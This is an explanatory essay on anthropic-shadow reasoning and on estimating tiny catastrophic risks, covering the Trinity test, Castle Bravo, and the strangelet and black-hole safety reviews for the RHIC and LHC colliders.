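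Some people infer that survival proves nothing, an argument Jessica Taylor describes and rejects in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*. In the popular version Taylor gives, nuclear war could have wiped out humanity in the 1960s in 99% of possible worlds, and anyone who wondered about it afterwards would still live in the remaining 1%. If this argument were sound, even a long record without a catastrophe would not be evidence against a risk of extinction.

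### The anthropic shadow

The best-known academic version is *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which mainly covers natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Scientists estimate how often these happen partly from the traces they leave in the ground. *Anthropic Shadow* argues that such estimates are too low, because a planet that has suffered the worst disasters has no scientists to look for the traces.

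Suppose that a catastrophe had a probability P of happening in some past period, and that observers had a probability Q of surviving it. If we take the existence of observers today as evidence, Bayes' theorem gives

P(catastrophe happened | observers exist) = PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

The numerator is the chance that the catastrophe happened and observers survived. The denominator adds the chance that it never happened, 1 − P.

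If P is 10% and Q is one half, the result is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 5.3%. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, the catastrophe would strike 100, and observers would survive on 50 of those. The other 900 would escape, so 950 planets would have observers, and 50 of those 950 would have the catastrophe in their past. Observers who took this share for the true probability would underestimate it by a factor of 1.9.

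The bias grows as the catastrophe becomes deadlier. "Anthropic Shadow" gives the example of a catastrophe with a 50% chance of happening and a 10% chance that humanity survives it. Its apparent probability, judged from the survivors' past, is 9.1%, so the true probability is 5.5 times as high. As the chance of survival approaches zero, this factor rises without limit. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we can have no confidence in any estimate based on history for an event that would certainly kill everyone.

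Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call the unobservable part of history the anthropic shadow. For instance, nobody will ever find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit the Earth within the last million years, because the impact would have prevented humans from existing. They argue that the missing crater doesn't show that such impacts are improbable. They limit the claim to dangers that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, that are uncertain enough, and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from records on Earth. Estimates of the chance of a collision with a black hole are much less affected, because astronomers can base them on observations of the rest of the galaxy.

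### Why survival still counts

The formula is correct, but it assumes P is known, and people who study the past are trying to find P. Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to finding it.

Suppose that a planet has had five huge eruptions in 100 centuries, and that each had an even chance of killing everyone. Its inhabitants want to know whether the chance of an eruption is 5% or 10% per century. By the formula, survivors on a planet with a 10% risk should expect to find eruptions in about 5.3% of past centuries. Among survivors, a record of five in 100 therefore favours 10% over 5%, by about 2.5 to 1.

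But the inhabitants also know that they are alive. Their chance of surviving all 100 centuries was about 8% if the risk of an eruption was 5% per century, and only 0.6% if it was 10%. Survival favours the lower risk by about 13 to 1. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour 5% by about 5 to 1. This is exactly the answer someone would reach if they flipped a coin 100 times, got five heads, and wanted to know whether its chance of heads was 5% or 10%.

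The two effects always cancel out in this model. The probability of surviving *n* periods with *k* eruptions is proportional to

P^*k* × (1 − P)^(*n* − *k*) × Q^*k*

The last factor doesn't contain P, so it doesn't affect comparisons between values of P. Ćirković and colleagues give an equivalent expression when they extend their model to a series of disasters. If every value of P is equally likely at the start, as they assume, the expression leads to Laplace's rule of succession, with no correction for a shadow.

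Thomas thinks that believers in the anthropic shadow neglect a base rate, like a doctor who reads a test result without asking how common the disease is. They take survival as given when they interpret the record of eruptions, but forget that survival is itself evidence against a high risk.

Thomas points out that we didn't choose the Earth from a list of planets we already knew had survived. This distinguishes our case from the familiar cases of biased sampling that make the idea of a shadow tempting. Someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes learns little about how many small fish are in the pond. Someone who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns little about whether the diet prevents heart attacks, since people who died young could not have been in the group. But if a researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all ten had reached 100,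 their survival would be excellent evidence for the diet.

To test whether it matters that the dead can't observe anything, he imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and would have survived any eruption on Earth. She sees from the Earth's history that life there has lasted a long time, and concludes that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack lives on Earth and knows the same history. The only relevant thing he knows that she doesn't is "I am Jack", which is no more likely if eruptions are rare than if they are common. So if Jill may treat the Earth's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare, Jack may too.

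This is a strong argument. Jack could not have found evidence of a fatal eruption in his own past, but that doesn't change what follows from the evidence he has.

In an online discussion of the paper, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that we avoid the mistake of thinking most planets can support life by remembering that we had to find ourselves on one that does. He asked why we shouldn't correct for disasters in the same way. A commenter named Trammell replied that a long history of life is evidence about the Earth, and that it would indeed be a mistake to extend it to other planets. Evidence about the Earth is enough for anyone who wants to know whether the Earth is safe.

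### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Thomas treats the continued existence of people as something we learn. On another view, we should take our existence for granted from the start, so it can't be evidence for anything. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) describes the same disagreement in the philosophy of physics, and its argument works only if the existence of life can be evidence.

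Philosophers have two main rules for such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, they should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who might have existed, which favours theories on which more observers exist.

Trammell worked through a simple case in the discussion under Rose's post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), in which Rose recommended Thomas's paper. Suppose a civilisation lasts one or two centuries, with the same number of people in each. At the outset, it is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to face a 50% chance of extinction after the first century. By ordinary reasoning, people who reach the second century should lower their credence in the dangerous case from 50% to 33%. The table compares this with what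 the two rules imply, and adds versions with very many inhabited planets that all face the same risk.

| Way of reasoning | Credence in danger, first century | Credence in danger, second century |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 50% | 33% |
| Self-sampling, one planet | 60% | 33% |
| Self-sampling, very many planets | 57% | 40% |
| Self-sampling, very many planets, counting only people alive in the same century | 50% | 50% |

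The 60% comes from a different puzzle, the doomsday argument. If the civilisation is likely to end early, a larger share of its people live in the first century, so someone living then has some reason to expect an early end. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) notes that a civilisation that spreads to other planets could easily produce a billion times as many people as one that soon dies out, which would make this reason overwhelming. The self-indication assumption cancels the effect because it gives more weight to the possibility that there are many people.

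Under both rules, therefore, survival is evidence of lower danger. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, pointed out that the rules can still give different probabilities when there are other inhabited planets, as the third row shows. Trammell replied that self-sampling ends with a higher probability of danger because the doomsday argument had already raised the starting probability. Survival still halves the odds of danger, as it does in ordinary reasoning.

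Only the last row contains a full anthropic shadow. It requires very many planets and a narrow reference class, which is the group of observers from which people consider themselves randomly drawn. Toby Crisford reached a similar conclusion in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 forum post, and found the narrow reference class very problematic. Trammell doubts that anyone has defended such a narrow class. It would mean that people in the second century could never learn anything from having reached that century.

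A disaster that strikes before any observers have evolved poses a harder problem for the critics. If there are many planets, every observer lives on one that escaped such a disaster, so self-sampling gives survival no weight as evidence, even with a broad reference class. Many of the impacts and eruptions that worried Ćirković and colleagues are of this kind, but the Trinity test is not, because billions of people lived before it.

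Thomas thinks people should match their credences to known chances in ordinary situations, and his case doesn't depend on either rule. He thinks it would be absurd if nobody could reason about a coin toss without first working out how many people would exist after each result.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom do not seem to have published a reply. Philosophers still disagree about the foundations. Azhar and Linnemann argue in *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle* (2025) that even the phrase "our presence as observers" has no single interpretation. Burock argues in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (2025) that the logic of selection is the same for any set of things, whether or not they are observers, which supports Thomas's use of coins and Martians. Anyone who claims that survival is no evidence at all now needs to say which rule they are using.

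### Trinity and the Cold War

If a 20-kiloton explosion either always ignites the air or never does, the dispute over the anthropic shadow doesn't change what we can conclude from the Trinity test. Nobody would be alive now if such explosions ignited the air, so even someone who accepts the shadow can rule out ignition by bombs of that size.

The two views differ if every explosion has its own chance of igniting the air. If someone is again torn between a 3% risk and no risk, Thomas holds that one safe test slightly lowers their credence in the 3% risk, as any other safe outcome would, while a believer in the full shadow holds that it stays at 50%. The difference hardly matters after one test, but with a 3% risk each time, the chance of surviving all 500 or so explosions in the atmosphere was about one in four million. Thomas would regard the 3% risk as refuted, whereas a consistent believer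 in the full shadow would still give it a credence of 50%, which is very hard to accept.

The case for Trinity's safety never depended on this dispute. An observer safely away from Earth would have had just as much reason as a human to be persuaded by the Oak Ridge measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and by Bethe's argument that the elements in air and water survive inside stars.

The shadow matters when people cite past risks as precedents, because a list of gambles with human extinction can include only those that humanity survived. An unbroken record of survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If Thomas is right, a long record would still be evidence that the gambles were fairly safe.

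Even someone who accepts the anthropic shadow can learn from a clean record when a disaster would probably leave survivors. A lunar disease, for example, might have killed a great many people but left survivors who would remember it. Suppose the risk of nuclear war since 1949 had been 10% a year, and half of all such wars would have killed everybody. By the formula, survivors would see wars at a rate of 5.3% a year, and only about 1 in 64 groups of survivors would look back on 77 years without one. If we ignore the shadow, the chance of such a record is 1 in 3,000. The shadow therefore considerably weakens the evidence against a 10% annual risk, but a lot of that evidence remains.

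### Other planets and the age of the Earth

Some evidence about extinction would be useful even if the anthropic shadow were real. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) looked for such evidence in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* because they thought the Earth's survival gave a false sense of security. They wrote that we could have survived by luck even if a typical region of space were sterilised every 10,000 years.

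They considered several ways a planet could be destroyed. For example, it might fall into a tiny black hole, or a particle called a strangelet might convert it into a different form of matter. Astronomers would have noticed if either had happened to any planet from Mercury to Neptune, and neither has in 4.6 billion years. Many stars have survived for more than 10 billion years. People on Earth would probably have survived the loss of Neptune or a distant star, so these objects are a fairer sample than the Earth.

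This method fails for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier.

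To calculate how much earlier, Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time *t* by e^(−*t*/τ), the chance that a region of space had lasted until then, where τ is the average time before a catastrophe. If τ were less than 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. If it were less than 1.1 billion years, fewer than one in a thousand would. They therefore concluded, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes happen on average no more than about once per billion years.

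The physicist Adrian Kent quickly found a mistake in the first version of the argument. *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (Kent, 2005) points out that an asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed. If asteroids strike at a constant rate, a young planet and an old one have the same chance of surviving the next billion years, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence about the danger. The argument works only for something like vacuum decay, which could also have prevented the planet from forming. In a revised version dated two days later, Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent for spotting loopholes and used the formation date only for vacuum decay, and Kent withdrew the objection.

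Thomas thinks Tegmark and Bostrom didn't need to argue from planet formation, because 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay is already evidence. Using that evidence directly, he finds that τ is at least 4.5 billion years, compared with their 2.5 billion at the same level of confidence. The dispute about the anthropic shadow changes this limit by less than a factor of two.

### The age of humanity

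*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the age of our species to put an upper bound on the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes combined, including unknown ones. If that risk is μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). *Homo sapiens* has survived at least 200,000 years. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be about one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. The rule of three gives a limit between the two, 1 in 67,000. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the one-in-ten threshold gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 a year.

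These limits would be too low if humans needed a long, lucky history before anyone could study fossils. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore modelled how long it takes a species to develop science. In one example, a species typically dies out within 1,000 years, while science takes a million years to develop on average. The few species that develop science must then do so unusually fast, so their scientists would find only about 1,000 years of history behind them, whereas human scientists find at least 200,000. In the simplest model, where science arises by a single chance step, correcting for this bias raises the limits by at most a factor of two.

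The evidence becomes useless only if science nearly always takes close to 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Modern behaviour such as making art became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago. That difference of more than 100,000 years is too large for a fixed schedule. Thomas goes further and says that even a fixed schedule would not matter, because surviving the required 200,000 years would still show that a species was fairly safe.

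The limits also agree with other evidence. Fossils suggest that mammal species die out at a rate of at most about two per million years, and *Homo erectus* lasted for over 1.7 million years. The eruption of Toba in Indonesia, 74,000 years ago, is harder to reconcile with the limits. Ćirković and colleagues describe it as perhaps the one existential catastrophe that almost happened, since it may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and that most other great apes show no sign of a collapse at the time. If they are right, our ancestors did not need extraordinary luck to survive Toba.

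### Why these limits do not cover new technologies

Neither limit applies to dangers people created only recently. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude disasters that become possible only after an invention, such as nuclear annihilation or engineered microorganisms. They make an exception for particle accelerators, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume that the risk has stayed constant or fallen over human history, which isn't true of nuclear weapons. Almost all of humanity's 200,000 years passed before anyone had a nuclear bomb, so surviving them doesn't show whether people can live safely with one.

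For nuclear weapons, the record of survival starts only in 1945. Applied to the 81 years since Trinity, the method that gave 1 in 87,000 puts the annual risk of extinction from nuclear weapons below about 2.8%, a limit some 2,500 times higher. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that the real figure is well above the natural risk. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, as they assume for illustration, Kennedy's odds of at least one in three would imply a risk of at least 1 in 3,000 for 1962 alone, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes.

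In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) argues that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, hidden by the anthropic shadow, and that a surprisingly small human action could set it off. The paper's main example is runaway global warming. This argument has the same weakness as the anthropic shadow argument. If long survival is evidence that a catastrophe is rare, there is less reason to think that one is overdue.

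A simpler worry is that engineers create conditions nature has never tested. Sandberg's *Don't Worry* discusses a 1940 *Scientific American* article of nearly the same name, which reassured readers that a nuclear chain reaction could not run away. The article relied on a French experiment with a large mass of uranium under water, in which the reaction had died out because most of the neutrons were too fast to split further atoms. The French physicists had cautioned that this might be true only of their experiment. Engineers later made reactors possible by slowing the neutrons down, and the bomb possible by using materials that fast neutrons could split.

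## Errors in the calculation of a small risk

Even careful scientists make mistakes, and most people would put the chance of a serious error in any piece of scientific work higher than three in a million. Anyone who relies on a figure like Compton's therefore needs to consider how likely the reasoning behind it is to be wrong, and how likely the disaster would be in that case.

Kent asked Bethe about Compton's figure through an intermediary in 2000, as he describes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and thought it "far, far too large". But Bethe's own conclusion that ignition was impossible also came from a calculation.

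### The chance that the argument is flawed

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a hypothetical scientific report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is correct only if the report's argument is sound. A reader also has to allow for model error, the chance that the theory or calculation behind an estimate is wrong.

Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, and A that the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or flawed, so P(X) is the chance of X together with A, plus the chance of X together with not A. Writing each of these as a conditional probability gives

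P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose that its argument looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and that even if it is flawed, the catastrophe has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The second term alone adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the risk given in the report. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a far more likely explanation than a one in a billion accident. A proof that the catastrophe is impossible reduces the first term to zero but does not change the second.

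With the same chance of a flaw, an estimate of 10% would stay at almost exactly 10%. Model error of this size hardly matters for NASA's Artemis thresholds, but it matters a lot for any figure as small as Compton's. If the physicists at Trinity had given their argument a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of ignition given a flaw would have had to be below 0.3% to meet Compton's limit. Nobody seems to have estimated either probability. The second is much harder to estimate, because it means imagining how likely ignition would seem to someone who had just learned that the safety argument was worthless.

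### How often scientists make mistakes

Ord and colleagues collected several error rates to show that one in a thousand is a reasonable guess for how often a paper is seriously flawed. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 62% of retractions were for honest errors rather than misconduct. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws.

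To estimate how often scientists make mistakes in simple arithmetic, Ord and colleagues looked at hospitals, where people have good reason to be careful. Hospital staff make some mistake in about 5% of drug administrations, and get the dose wrong in 1 to 2%. Scientists who estimate risks have more time to check their work, so Ord and colleagues guess that these scientists get about one simple calculation in a thousand wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

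These rates are only a rough guide to the safety of a nuclear test. Most rounding errors don't change a paper's conclusion, and biomedical research may be more prone to error than physics. But the true rate would have to be many thousands of times lower before anyone could take a risk estimate of one in a billion at face value.

Checking the arithmetic would not catch every kind of mistake. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations, so that

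P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

Ord and colleagues give examples of errors in calculation, theory and modelling. Their calculation error is the one that lost NASA a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Their example of a mistaken theory is the one behind Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He based it on the rate at which the planet loses heat, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was producing more. They use a nuclear test as their example of a failed model.

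### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Castle* gives the predicted yield as 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, the largest of any American test.

The bomb's fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium. Its designers were relying on lithium-6, because a neutron hitting it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses very readily with deuterium. Lithium-6 made up less than 40% of the lithium, and the designers expected the rest, lithium-7, to do almost nothing. But the fastest neutrons from the fusion reactions broke lithium-7 into tritium and helium, and the extra tritium produced more fusion. (Ord and colleagues call this a decay, which is slightly wrong, since lithium-7 is stable until something hits it.) Los Alamos National Laboratory's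 *66 years ago* says only that scientists miscalculated the yield of a new kind of fuel. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) says that the exact details of the mistake were still secret.

The designers were far too confident in their yield forecasts that spring, for other bombs as well as Bravo. Of the five bombs in the series that had a forecast from before Bravo, four had yields outside the predicted range. Three exceeded it, and one, which was expected to release about a megaton, released only 0.11 megatons. After Bravo the designers revised their forecasts, mostly by widening the ranges, and four of the next five yields fell inside them.

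Fallout from Bravo drifted over inhabited islands. The military evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders and 28 American servicemen, according to the National Security Archive. The people of Rongelap, about 110 miles away, waited two days for evacuation and received an estimated 175 rad, enough to cause radiation sickness. The fallout also contaminated all 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Fukuryu Maru*. One of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of a liver disease that the radiation may have made worse. *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), puts the number of overexposed islanders at about 665.

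Kunkle and Ristvet do not think the unexpected yield was the main cause. A 6-megaton explosion would have produced a cloud nearly as large, and the fallout would still have reached Rongelap. They also report that the test's scientific staff had asked Los Alamos how high the yield could possibly be, and that the reply, sent eleven days before the test, allowed for 15 megatons. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already kept aircraft far enough away for an even bigger explosion, which may have saved their crews. If this account is right, the safety limit for the aircraft was adequate even though the predicted yield was wrong.

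Los Alamos overlooked an important reaction in 1954, so it could have done so in 1945. That is a fair reason to raise P(not A), the chance that the ignition argument contained a flaw. It has much less effect on P(X | not A), the chance of ignition if it did. A hydrogen bomb is built to burn, so an extra source of fuel makes a large difference to its yield. At the temperatures a bomb could produce around it, air and water were so far from burning that an overlooked reaction would have made no practical difference, even if it had multiplied the energy by 2.5, as the error at Bravo did.

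The two calculations also handled unknowns in opposite ways. Bravo's designers assumed that lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing, the lowest value it could have had. LA-602 assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they touched. To make the same mistake as Bravo's designers, it would have had to assume that nitrogen doesn't fuse at all. Bravo was also only as powerful as 750 Trinity bombs, far short of LA-602's figure of a hundred million.

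### Strangelets at Brookhaven

Half a century after Trinity, physicists again had to assess whether an experiment could destroy the Earth. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light. That July, *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter about black holes at Brookhaven. In his reply, the physicist Frank Wilczek brought up strangelets and compared them to ice-nine, a fictional substance that freezes any ocean it touches. The public became alarmed, and the laboratory's director commissioned a review from four physicists, including Wilczek.

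In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argue that a strangelet, a small lump of strange matter, could be dangerous only under four conditions. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, strangelets would have to last long enough to do harm, a collision would have to be able to make one, and it would need a negative charge so that it attracted ordinary nuclei and kept absorbing them. Experts thought each of these unlikely. Strangelets are cold and dense, while the collisions are extremely hot, so producing one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. In one model, the chance of making a typical dangerous strangelet during the collider's lifetime was about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

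That number is a P(X | A). Nobody could be certain enough of the model to treat the number as a final estimate. Jaffe and colleagues thought the theoretical case was convincing on its own, but they also used evidence from the Moon, which depended less on theory.

Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei, which have been hitting iron in the Moon's surface for billions of years without turning the Moon into strange matter. To bound the risk from RHIC, Jaffe and colleagues estimated the number of such collisions and divided it by a million, because most strangelets would break up before coming to rest in the rock. They compared the result with the 2 × 10¹¹ collisions they expected at RHIC over ten years. If 10²² natural collisions did no harm, for example, the risk from RHIC is at most about 2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10²², or 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The bound depends on which natural collisions count as similar to those at RHIC.

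| Collisions on the Moon | Number after the correction | Upper limit on the risk from RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold on iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | None |

"Gold" here stands for all the heaviest nuclei. Natural collisions that more closely resemble those at RHIC have been rarer, and the closest match gives no limit at all. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the first row because theory suggested that strangelets were easier to make at lower energies, so interpreting even the evidence from the Moon required some theory.

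### The loophole and the supernovae

At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) pointed out in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that a strangelet might survive at RHIC but not on the Moon. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus in lunar rock, the debris flies on at close to the speed of light, and a strangelet would probably break apart. At RHIC two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and survive. Nobody expected strangelets to form only in this way, but if they did, the Moon's survival would be no evidence that RHIC was safe.

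Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on with each other in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in the gas between the stars and end up inside new stars, which they would destroy in explosions like supernovae. A typical galaxy has no more than about five supernovae in a thousand years. From this they calculated that the chance of a dangerous strangelet was below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. At RHIC's planned rate, this limit is equivalent to 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years.

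They concluded that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent noticed that this doesn't follow. If the risk were as high as their limit, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point in those 500 million years would be about 63%. The first version of the Brookhaven review contained a similar misjudgement. It described limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, its authors removed the phrase and refined the limits by a factor of ten. Kent understood that the government had approved the collider partly on the basis of the first version, and in 2003 Brookhaven's website was still sending readers to it. (AI Impacts introduced another error when it wrote the revised limit of 10⁻⁵ as one in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred thousand.)

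Kent also stresses that these figures are upper limits and that the real risk could be zero. Buck, by contrast, presented Compton's three in a million as a risk rather than an upper limit.

The supernova argument also has a loophole, one of several that Kent (2000) considers in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. If a strangelet lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second, but far less than the millions of years a star takes to form, it would decay harmlessly in space, but at RHIC it would have time to stop and begin to grow. Jaffe and colleagues accepted that this was possible but called it "highly contrived".

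A theoretical argument that a disaster can't happen fails if some step in it is wrong. The Moon and the supernovae provide evidence even if physicists misunderstand strange matter, because the experiment has already happened in nature. But this evidence is weaker if the natural experiment differs from the artificial one in a way that matters, and both loopholes depend on a difference between them. Theory helps judge whether such a difference matters.

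That judgement greatly affected the limit for ALICE, an experiment that CERN was planning for its Large Hadron Collider, or LHC, at about 30 times RHIC's energy. Cosmic rays that energetic are much rarer, so the same method gave a limit about 53,000 times weaker, or roughly 1 in 10,000 a year. Dar and colleagues recommended finding a better argument. They added that the limit would be about 10¹¹ times stronger if iron nuclei were as good as lead at making strangelets.

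Jaffe and colleagues could set a firm limit on the risk of vacuum decay only from the fact that natural collisions had not caused it. They estimated that 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions could have affected our part of the universe, which gave a risk of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ over RHIC's lifetime. Ord and colleagues consider this argument flawed because it ignored observer selection. They point out that RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year. If Thomas is right that survival counts as ordinary evidence, the original argument was sounder than Ord and colleagues thought.

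### An objection that fits every estimate

Dar and colleagues took about 30 steps to derive their limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ on the annual risk. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%, more than a million times that limit. The risk of catastrophe is not itself 0.3%, because a mistake in a calculation about supernovae would not create dangerous strangelets. A catastrophe would still require all four unlikely conditions to hold.

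A mistake in an argument for safety usually takes a person back to what they believed without that argument, and for a speculative catastrophe that may already be a very low probability. Ord and colleagues give too little weight to this when they discuss the LHC. They suppose that society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the machine, and that its safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, which they think is too bold to assume without a substantial argument. But physicists had reasons to doubt that a disaster would happen, and many of the possible flaws would not affect those reasons.

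A more general reply is that any argument might contain an undetected flaw, so if that possibility were enough to discredit a safety estimate, nobody could show that anything was safe, including dropping a pencil. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related worry, known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities matter, a terrible enough threat could justify banning almost anything.

Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of any way dropping a pencil could end the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. Strangelets are different because physicists had described how a collider might make them. This argument works for pencils, but it doesn't settle how plausible a mechanism has to be before it counts. Jaffe and colleagues complained that no limit can be put on the risk if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics.

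Ord and colleagues also admit that their own paper might be wrong. If there were a 90% chance that readers should take the estimate of one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that they should raise it to one in a million, the result would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the original estimate. They do not distrust every small number, since people can calculate the odds of winning a lottery well.

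### When a second argument helps

The best answer to model error is a second argument that would fail for different reasons. Suppose two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance of happening when both are flawed, model error adds only one in a billion to the estimated risk, and the original estimate becomes believable.

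Independent arguments are difficult to construct. If there were a 1 in 100,000 chance that both arguments relied on the same false assumption, that would be ten times as likely as two separate mistakes. Repeating a calculation on another computer catches arithmetic errors, but it would not have corrected the predicted yield of Castle Bravo if every version left out the reaction with lithium-7. Ord and colleagues suggest using different theories and models, and having one team try to show that the danger is real while another assesses it neutrally.

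"Probing the Improbable" praises the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano for a 2008 safety case in which each argument limits the danger if the one before it fails. They were responding to fears that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would make black holes. Their first argument was that, according to several theories, such black holes would evaporate almost at once. If the black holes were stable instead, they could be dangerous at the LHC but harmless when made by cosmic rays only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which seemed incompatible with being stable. If they were stable and also lost their charge, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

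Giddings and Mangano's paper gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano put it at less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, and questions whether anyone can rely on such a number when the chance that it is wrong is so much larger than the number itself. Three good arguments are an excellent reason to run a collider, but they can't justify that much certainty.

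The Moon and supernova arguments are useful together because they would fail under different conditions. For both to fail, strangelets would have to form only at low speed and also decay before a star could form. For there to be a danger, the theoretical objections would have to be wrong as well. The two arguments are not fully independent, though, because they use the same measurements of cosmic rays. Bethe's 1946 article and LA-602 similarly provided two lines of support for the case against atmospheric ignition.

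In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, bgarfinkel suggests that people stay most worried about the risks that are hardest to analyse, because clear models and evidence usually lower the estimated risk. Someone who lacks them may reasonably keep worrying, even if the danger would turn out to be small. Goddard took roughly this position when he insisted on a strict lunar quarantine.

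## From a risk that was taken to a risk that may be taken

Even if historians could establish exactly what chance of igniting the atmosphere a careful physicist should have estimated in July 1945, they would still have to ask whether it was right to go ahead with the test. People sometimes take risks they should have refused and come to no harm.

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal just as the bridge begins to lift, and offers to jump the gap. This would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. A sane passenger would refuse. If the driver jumped anyway and landed safely, he would have shown that he took a 1% risk, but not that he should have taken it, and he would have no better case for jumping at the next bridge.

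Häggström thinks the Manhattan Project also went ahead despite real doubt, though the call for further work he quotes comes from LA-602, a report written after the Trinity test.

Comparing the sizes of two risks can directly settle a decision only if the risks are alternatives in that decision. Hansson illustrates this, in an essay that Curry reprints, with the argument that someone must accept exposure to a chemical because lightning is more dangerous. The argument fails because nobody is being offered a choice between the chemical and lightning. Similarly, the Trinity test is not an alternative to anything people are deciding now.

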